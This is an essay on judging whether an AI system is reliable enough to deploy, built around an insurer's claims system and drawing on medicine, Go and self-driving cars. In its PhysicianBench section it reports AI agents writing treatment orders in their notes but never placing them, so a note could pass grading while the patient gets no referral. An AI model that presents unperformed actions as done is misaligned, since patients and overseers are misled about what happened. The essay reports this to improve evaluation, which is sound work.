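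More encouragingly, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *ResTNet* that a network mixing transformer layers with conventional ones cut the attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 set openings. However, they used the existing attacker rather than training a new one against their network, and Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is easy to defend against. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has since adopted a transformer design and plays more strongly. Since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost, greater strength is little reason to think the vulnerability is gone.

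Go players had used KataGo for about three years before this, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. An ordinary test would not have found it either. Such a weakness may be tolerable in a system that reads X-rays, because the images are not designed to fool it. But some of the insurer's customers do try to fool its system, and a fraudster who finds a trick that works can use it again or sell it.

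### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A language model can state a rule in words, so it can be given the questions a teacher would use to test a student's understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such questions work for people only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

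Let f* be the correct way to sort examples into instances and non-instances of a concept, and let F be the set of ways people actually sort them. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any member of F that gets them all right must be f*. A model may sort examples in a way that is not in F, so it can answer every keystone question correctly and still differ from f* on other examples, which the paper calls Potemkin understanding.

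Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example as asked. It also misclassified just over a quarter of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

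It is unclear how much of this is peculiar to machines. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it, and the paper relies on examples of mistakes that people supposedly would not make, without a human comparison group. Some of the answers are also debatable, such as whether a Reddit post displays a particular psychological bias. The researchers anticipated the objection that one definition is a thin test. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with understanding a concept, its later answers were only modestly better.

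The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Newer models in the study were not always better. When asked to judge examples they had just produced, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for inconsistency, on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, and the later o3-mini scored 0.03. But when models graded their own answers to follow-up questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

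A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. If a supplier tells an insurer that its system passed the adjusters' licensing exam, the insurer learns how the system would do on more exam questions. The insurer would learn much more from a human candidate's pass, because people who pass can usually also handle a claim.

### Orders written down but never placed

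Handling a claim includes acting on it, and here too a written answer can mislead. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agents had to find the relevant data in a simulated hospital record system, decide on treatment, place orders and write notes. The tasks had 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completed a task only if it passed every checkpoint for that task. To check an order, the grading software looked for the order itself in the patient's record.

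The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed only about 10% on all three. So the model completed some tasks reliably, and it failed about 43% on all three attempts. Running it again would not have fixed most of those failures.

About half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and about a fifth concerned actions. Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely and found that neither model often reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, the reasoning left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action was missing, the agent had usually written the correct order in its note but never placed it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 called for an urgent cardiology referral in its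 plan but did not create one.

That task asked for a management plan saved as a text file, so the agent's output might be read as a proposal for a doctor to act on. Some of these failures may therefore come from unclear instructions as much as from a lack of competence. Either way, the patient does not get the referral, and the agent would have passed a test that graded only the notes.

Results like these go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, completed 27.7% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues' leaderboard still listed nothing newer in June, although GPT-5.5 had come out a month after GPT-5.4, and later models may do much better. The method of checking the record instead of the note will remain useful. The insurer should likewise compare the payment that went out with the letter that explains it.

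### Is tested performance enough?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that evidence that a system works is often enough to justify using it, even if no one can explain how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because they had evidence that the drugs worked. Medicine also has a long record of harmful treatments based on convincing theories. If a plausible mechanism is such a poor guide, demanding explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system because its reasoning sounds better, and patients would be worse off.

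The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view of high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin objects to building an opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards. Such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. Rudin argues that a model people can understand is often just as accurate when the data come as meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous convictions.

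*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) provides the best example for Rudin's side. A project in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of them, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A system that sent them home as low-risk cases would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see. Testing on the hospitals' own records would not have revealed the problem, since the pattern held in those records.

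London's argument is strong as long as the system behaves as it did in the test and is used on the same sort of cases. London accepts this limit and would restrict systems to tasks for which somebody has verified their accuracy. But the comparison between software and drugs is weaker than it looks. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a retrained model may behave differently even if its score is unchanged, as D'Amour and colleagues showed. The asthma case raises a further problem, because deploying the system would have changed the cases.

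Rudin's remedy also has limits. Reading a model helps only if the reader recognises a bad rule, and some bad rules look sensible. A readable model is also of little use for interpreting a customer's rambling letter, because no short list of rules can process letters as well as a language model. The insurer could still use a language model to extract the date, cause and amount, then determine the payment using written rules that any adjuster can check. The language model would still misread some letters, but nobody would have to guess how the policy terms affected the decision.

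London seems right about cases that resemble the test, where measured accuracy is better evidence than anyone's opinion of the system's reasoning. For other cases there is no such measurement, so evidence about how the system reaches its answers becomes much more valuable.

### What to check besides the score

A score of 97% on a fair sample supports a fairly narrow prediction about the insurer's system. Anything wider needs evidence of its own.

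| What the insurer wants to claim | Evidence it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| It will get about 97% of next month's claims right | None, if the software and the mix of claims stay the same |
| It will do as well in another state | A test on claims from that state |
| It follows the policy and ignores the look of the file | Altered claims, as described below |
| The retrained version is equivalent | The same tests again, with the two versions' answers compared claim by claim |
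| Fraudsters cannot steer it | Skilled people who try to, and who try afresh after each repair |

If untested cases are few, the score still limits how far they can lower the overall success rate. Suppose 5% of next month's claims come from a new pet insurance product. If the system still gets 97% of the other claims right, its overall success rate will be between about 92% (every pet claim wrong) and about 97% (every pet claim right). Narrowing that range requires testing the system on pet claims.

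Testing at other sites is the most direct check for shortcuts, because a cue specific to one site tends to be absent at others. Without the Indiana test, the X-ray study would have looked like a success. The check only works if the test sites were not used in training. If the insurer trains on claims from all its branches and tests on new claims from the same branches, a cue such as a branch's letterhead will help the model in both training and testing.

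Changing the inputs can show which cue a system is using. The insurer might take 200 old claims, remove the surplus photographs from each and run them again. If 30 decisions change although the remaining evidence is sufficient, the number of photographs is influencing about 15% of decisions in that sample. The insurer should also make changes that ought to affect the decision, such as moving the date of an accident to the day after the policy expired, because a system that ignored its input would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same.

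As with the targeted tests, the engineers who repair the system should not see all of the altered claims, and the insurer should replace the claims regularly. The researchers who defended KataGo knew which weakness they were trying to remove, but new versions of the ring attack still succeeded.

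## Deciding how good is good enough

A deployer who knows where a system fails and what its score can predict still has to decide whether the system performs well enough to use. Before testing starts, the insurer should write down an acceptance standard, the performance a system must show before it goes live. By the time results arrive, the insurer will have spent money on the system and told staff about it, so people will find reasons to excuse a result that falls slightly short.

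### Choosing the comparator

The insurer's system beats the clerks, who got 95% of claims right, but it could still be worse than the firm's best adjusters or a rival supplier's system. The current process is usually the right baseline for deciding whether to deploy at all, as long as the insurer measures it as it actually runs, with backlogs and tired staff.

Sometimes the alternative to an imperfect AI system is no service. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a system that detects it in photographs taken at primary care clinics. They cite evidence that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations on the recommended schedule. They also cite three studies in which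 ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by a strict reference standard. Those studies involved other patients, so they don't prove that the system outperforms specialists, but they suggest that requiring near-perfect detection would hold the system to a higher standard than specialists meet.

Self-driving cars are usually compared with a human driver, but it is hard to decide which kind of driver to use. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a UK Government consultation on safety principles, Britain's Law Commissions considered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver could take on more risk by switching to a car that is only slightly safer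 than average. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that the comparison should use crash rates from the car's operating domain, meaning the stated conditions in which it may drive. A national average includes crashes on rural roads and in storms, which a city robotaxi may never encounter.

Beating the comparator may not be enough if a further improvement is cheap. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes ALARP, a criterion from other industries that requires an operator to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, the insurer could not ignore errors in its handwritten estimates just because the system already beat the clerks, since reviewing those estimates costs far less than the errors do.

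### Pricing the errors

A success rate counts every error equally. The expected cost per case weights each kind of error by its price:

expected cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that a case contains the first kind of error, c₁ is the cost of that error, and so on. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends this measure for every system that sorts cases into categories, and notes that the ordinary error rate is a special case of it.

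Suppose two suppliers offer the insurer a system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97% | 98% |
| Ordinary errors | 3% × $50 = $1.50 | 1.9% × $50 = $0.95 |
| Severe errors | None | 0.1% × $5,000 = $5.00 |
| Expected cost per claim | $1.50 | $5.95 |

System B makes fewer errors than System A but costs about four times as much, $59,500 a day against $15,000. Ten severe errors a day account for $50,000 of B's cost. B would cost about the same as A if it made only about one severe error a day.

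The insurer has to price the clerks' errors in the same way, because their 95% success rate alone doesn't determine whether B would be an improvement. If each error costs $50, the clerks' errors cost an average of $2.50 a claim, and B would be worse. But if 0.1% of claims contain a $5,000 error and the other errors cost $50 each, the average is $7.45 a claim, and B would be better.

These prices can't be known exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. A is the cheaper system as long as a severe error costs more than $550, so the insurer can choose it whether the true figure is $3,000 or $8,000. Counting only the insurer's own losses is a more serious mistake than using a rough estimate. A wrongly refused claim saves the insurer money, so unless the price of that error includes the harm to the customer, the formula will favour a system that refuses too many claims.

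An error also does little harm if somebody stops it in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) expresses expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that it causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. If reviewers caught half of B's severe errors before payment, its expected cost would drop to $3.45 plus the cost of the reviews. The standard should therefore apply to the system together with the safeguards it will have in use.

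Suppliers may not offer figures of this kind. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three research conferences in 2024. At the two conferences outside healthcare, over half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, which amounts to assuming that a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad.

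### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common its target is. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Suppose a screening system scores 90% on both, and 1% of the 10,000 people it screens have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 people who are ill, but also 990 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

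If 20% of the people had the disease, 69% of the same system's alarms would be real. A supplier that tests its system in a specialist clinic, where disease is common, can therefore report a higher figure than a general practice would see.

A detector with many false alarms can still be worth using. Suppose 3% of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs $1,000, and a false alarm costs $20 in staff time. A detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity misses 30 frauds a day and flags 970 honest customers, which costs $49,400. A detector that never flags anything is right more often, 97% of the time against 90%, but costs $300,000 a day. If only 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, the working detector would cost $20,980 a day, mostly from false alarms, while ignoring fraud would cost $10,000. An acceptance standard for a detector should therefore state the base rate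 it assumes, which here is the share of claims that are fraudulent.

### Floors, and failures that no average may offset

A system can have a low expected cost overall and still do badly on one document type, as the insurer's does on handwritten estimates, with a 60% success rate. The standard can prevent this by setting a minimum success rate, such as 90% for every document type with more than 50 claims a day. The insurer can still deploy the system on the other claims and leave handwritten ones to adjusters until the system improves.

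A minimum standard for each category of cases matters most when the categories are groups of people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine an automated driving system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If pedestrians had accounted for 200 of every 1,000 deaths, their deaths would rise to 400 while all other deaths fell from 800 to 100. The added risk would fall on pedestrians, who never chose the technology. Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, only one of which is a limit on total risk.

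A standard that counted only collisions would miss other harms, such as robotaxis blocking the road. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, but people can die when a stationary car delays a fire engine.

Some failures should block deployment even if the system performs well on average. For the insurer, these might include sending one customer's medical records to another or refusing claims because of a customer's ethnicity. Koopman and Widen give the example of a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it detects no traffic. They expect that people would find this automated breach of traffic law unacceptable even if it reduced rear-end collisions and made roads safer overall.

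No test can prove that a listed failure will never happen, so each entry also needs a safeguard outside the model, such as software that blocks an email if the attachment belongs to a different customer. The insurer should also limit losses that occur together, because one bad day can bankrupt a firm even if its expected cost, averaged over many days, is low. Srivastava and Sah recount how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying software with a configuration error. A cap on what the system may pay out in an hour without a person's approval would protect the insurer from a similar loss.

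### A medical trial with targets set in advance

Abràmoff and colleagues designed the retinopathy trial with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial had to show that the system, IDx-DR, had a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% risk of passing either test by luck. It also set higher targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.

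The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, and 819 had complete results. The system flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Both estimates exceeded the targets, as the paper reports, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%.

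Most of the errors were among the less serious ones. The system missed only one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers also used a cross-sectional scan of the retina to identify such disease, the system missed four of 51.

Of the 73 people who finished the procedures without complete results, 40 lacked a reference grading and 33 had photographs that the system rejected as too poor to read. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the floor. Ten of the 33 had the disease, and counting them as missed would lower the raw sensitivity from 87% to 83%. A deployer should decide beforehand how to count cases without an answer, because otherwise a system can score higher by giving no result on hard cases.

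Setting a minimum for the share of each group that gets an answer would also help. The system's sensitivity did not differ significantly by race, but 47% of the people without complete results were Black, compared with 28% of the people with complete results. The paper reports no significant racial difference between the two sets, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

About 73% of the system's alarms were real, partly because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients midway through the study. Among the 500 other participants, 19% had the disease, and at that rate about 69% of alarms would be real. In a clinic where 5% of patients had it, about a third would be. The FDA authorised the system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the result.

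### The careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets its standard for cars in words. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances. To judge this, the secretary must prepare safety principles that aim to ensure that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads will be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

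This part of the Act had not come into force by 12 June 2026, and nobody can authorise a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the principles. The government published a draft on 17 June. Comments close on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS.

The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver. The government considered a higher standard, but concluded that nobody had defined one and that it would delay the cars and their benefits. It also rejected a numerical target because Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce meaningful statistics, crash rates vary between types of road, and the results would arrive only after the secretary had made the decision.

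Instead, the draft has ten principles for how the vehicle drives, such as responding to hazards and interacting safely with emergency services. One requires vehicles to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would rule out Koopman and Widen's imagined system. Any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places.

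Examiners can observe a car's behaviour before it carries its first passenger, an advantage over crash statistics. But as with the adjusters' licensing exam, passing is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. A car may pass every part of the test and then fail in a situation that any licensed driver would manage, as a Waymo did at the traffic break on Interstate 280. The "careful and competent" standard is also vague, as members of the public told government researchers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite standard for automated lane-keeping, based on the proficiency of a driver who qualifies to train as a driving examiner.

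### "Appropriate" accuracy in European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life, but sets no numerical threshold. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, ties the level to the system's purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

That makes other systems part of the comparison, whereas the British test compares cars with people. The two standards can give different results, because a system might match the best technology available but do worse than experienced staff, or outperform every human but do worse than a newer product.

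The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. This helps a deployer, but the stated figure may be a simple success rate measured on someone else's cases. The insurer would still have to estimate what the system's errors would cost and test it on its own claims.

These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The original date for many stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that the change was in force.

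### Releasing early or waiting

A demanding standard has a drawback, because people must live with the old process until a system meets it. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND, models how such a delay affects road deaths. In one scenario, self-driving cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of American miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

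Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says this did not influence the research.

Little of the gain from releasing self-driving cars early comes from the initial 10% improvement in safety. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and drove 5% of the miles would have saved about 185 of them, while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have saved over 26,000. The argument for early release therefore depends mostly on whether it makes the much safer cars arrive sooner. RAND expects that it will, because the cars improve as they drive more miles.

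Waymo's record partly supports this. The UK Government cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo needed public roads to achieve this, as Kalra and Groves would expect, but it used a limited fleet. This suggests that regulators have options between letting everyone buy cars that are barely safer than human drivers and waiting for near-perfect ones.

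Koopman and Widen object to judging a release by its total risk alone, partly because a release can transfer risk from some people to others. If annual deaths fell from 1,000 to 900, the technology might have saved 300 people and killed 200 others through mistakes that a human driver would not have made. Supporters of early release can reply that waiting would sacrifice the 300, and that nobody knows beforehand who belongs to either group. This is a good reply if everyone's risk falls, but it fails if the new victims are mainly people whose risk rises, such as pedestrians.

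So far, the crash data do not show such a shift for Waymo. The company claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The evidence on emergency crews is less reassuring. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of San Francisco's 74 reported incidents occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district, though it is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls.

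Accountability is a further concern, because a court can punish a reckless driver, but there is no driver to punish when software controls the car. The law can still assign responsibility. The British Act requires a designated company to answer for each authorised vehicle. The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Concern about accountability is a reason to settle before release who will pay and who will be responsible, but it does not show that the success rate must be higher.

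People also tolerate fewer errors from machines than from other people. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites an experiment in which people would accept automated cars only if they were much safer than human drivers. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute such demands to several psychological causes, including greater outrage at harm by machines and illusory superiority, the tendency to think oneself better than average. A car 10% safer than the average driver can seem less safe than their own driving to people who overrate themselves in this way.

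Public reaction can affect how many people die, even though none of this shows that a death caused by software is worse than one caused by a driver. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life, and concluded that the right answer is "probably somewhere in between". Explaining the standard may help a little. In the British government's workshops, people were more willing to accept the careful and competent driver as a benchmark once they understood that this was a higher standard than the average driver.

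The insurer faces an easier version of this choice because it can reverse most of its errors. If every error costs $50, system A saves $1 a claim compared with the clerks, so each day of delay costs $10,000. Waiting three months for a better version would cost about $900,000, and the insurer could install that version later even if it deployed A now. Delay makes sense if early errors would do lasting harm, or if the insurer cannot yet tell whether A performs better than the clerks. Kalra and Groves found the same difficulty with cars, since there was no accepted method for showing that a car had reached whatever safety threshold regulators chose.

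## Testing whether the system meets the standard

The insurer needs to test a system on enough claims to tell whether it meets the acceptance standard. Suppose the system must beat the clerks, who get 95% of claims right, and it gets 194 of 200 test claims right, or 97%. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 94% to 99%, so a system slightly worse than the clerks could have produced this result. If it gets 970 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to about 96% to 98%, which is good evidence that the system is better than the clerks.

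The margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured success rate and n is the number of test cases. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many cases. The number of claims the insurer handles in a year hardly matters, so a small insurer needs about as large a test as a big one.

### What a run without failures proves

The formula breaks down if the system makes no errors in the test, because it then gives a margin of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three instead. If a system's true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

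(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

f ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. If a system handles 1,000 claims without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of handling them all correctly.

The bound is much weaker for a slice. Only 2% of claims have handwritten estimates, so a random sample of 1,000 claims contains about 20 of them. If the system gets all 20 right, its failure rate on such claims could still be as high as 14%. Even a perfect score on all 1,000 claims would therefore not show that the system meets a 90% floor on handwritten estimates.

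The insurer could show this by testing the system on 29 handwritten claims and finding no errors, since a system that gets 90% right would have just under a 5% chance of doing that (0.9^29). But a test that allows no errors rejects many good systems. A system that gets 95% of handwritten claims right is comfortably above the floor, yet it has only a 23% chance of getting 29 in a row right. A larger test that allows some errors distinguishes good systems from bad ones more reliably. In each test below, a system that falls short of the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing.

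| Requirement | Test | Errors allowed | Chance that a good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the clerks' 95% overall | 1,000 random claims | 38 | 94%, if it gets 97% right |
| At least 90% on handwritten estimates | 200 handwritten claims | 12 | 80%, if it gets 95% right |
| Severe errors in fewer than 1 claim in 10,000 | 30,000 random claims, checked for severe errors | 0 | 74%, if it makes 1 in 100,000 |

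The insurer receives 30,000 claims in three days, and checking them at $2 each costs $60,000. That would be worth paying before deploying a system like B, whose severe errors cost $50,000 a day. To bound a harm's rate at one in a million claims, the insurer would have to check 3 million, which would take 300 days to arrive. For harms that rare, the insurer has to rely on safeguards such as the cap on payments.

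### How far a car would have to drive

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by the death rate, or about 275 million miles, all without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

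That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles if they are 20% safer and 215 billion if they are only 5% safer.

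Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the system matches human drivers. For deaths, though, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before release. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

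### Waymo's record against human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. This does not show that Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers, because the calculation requires all 275 million miles to be free of deaths and takes its human death rate from all American roads, whereas Waymo drives in a handful of cities. Waymo says it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant one.

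The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for the human benchmark. That is about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large gap, so the result depends on whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total mileage. It includes only passenger vehicles, on the types of road its own cars use, in the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes both vehicles' miles, so in a comparison with a single company's fleet, counting the collision once would make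 people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

Differences in reporting are harder to remove. Waymo has to report even minor contact, but NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be about 74% below the human rate, instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

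The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also uses the average driver as the benchmark. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also pools every version of its software, because splitting the record would leave too few miles for each. The results therefore reveal more about the fleet's performance over several years than about the version on the road today.

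Waymo employees wrote the analysis, though they used public crash reports and published the data for others to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed study that the UK Government cites, is an earlier version of this analysis. It found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

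### Checks by outsiders

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers. They read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The study is only partly independent because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports.

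Crash rates based on small samples are unreliable, as Waymo's results by city show. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that only about 555,000 of the study's almost 50 million miles were from Austin. At the study's average human rate, drivers would have about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result substantially. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

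*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If Waymo's cars have reduced intersection collisions more than other crashes, intersection collisions should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The paper concludes that this method and the mileage-based one give results in the same direction, although the mix of crash types cannot show whether the total number of crashes has fallen.

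None of these comparisons counts broken rules that cause no crash. A Waymo that drives into a closed lane and out again adds miles to the record but no crashes, so it slightly lowers the crash rate. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed, because police data omit such vehicles too. A regulator who cares about closed lanes, school buses or emergency scenes needs a separate count of each. The insurer has the same problem if it relies on complaints, because some customers accept a wrong refusal without complaining.

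### Consistency and other parts of reliability

A good average can also conceal erratic behaviour. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, whether the system gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, whether it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats
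- predictability, whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail
- safety, in the narrow sense of how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

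To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran every task five times and calculated

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all of them fail, and close to 0 if about half succeed.

Suppose the insurer runs ten claims five times each through two systems, and both get 80% of the runs right. The first gets eight claims right every time and two wrong every time, so C = 1. The second gets each claim right in four runs out of five, so each claim scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and C is also 0.36.

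The steady system's errors are easier to plan for, because the insurer can work out what the two claims have in common and send similar ones to an adjuster. The erratic system might handle a claim correctly in the test and get an identical one wrong the next day, but its errors may be easier to reduce. If its runs are independent, taking the majority answer from five runs raises its success rate from 80% to 94%, but takes five times the computation. Rerunning the steady system would change nothing. C shows what kind of errors a system makes, but the insurer still needs the success rate to know how many there are, because a system that always failed would also score 1.

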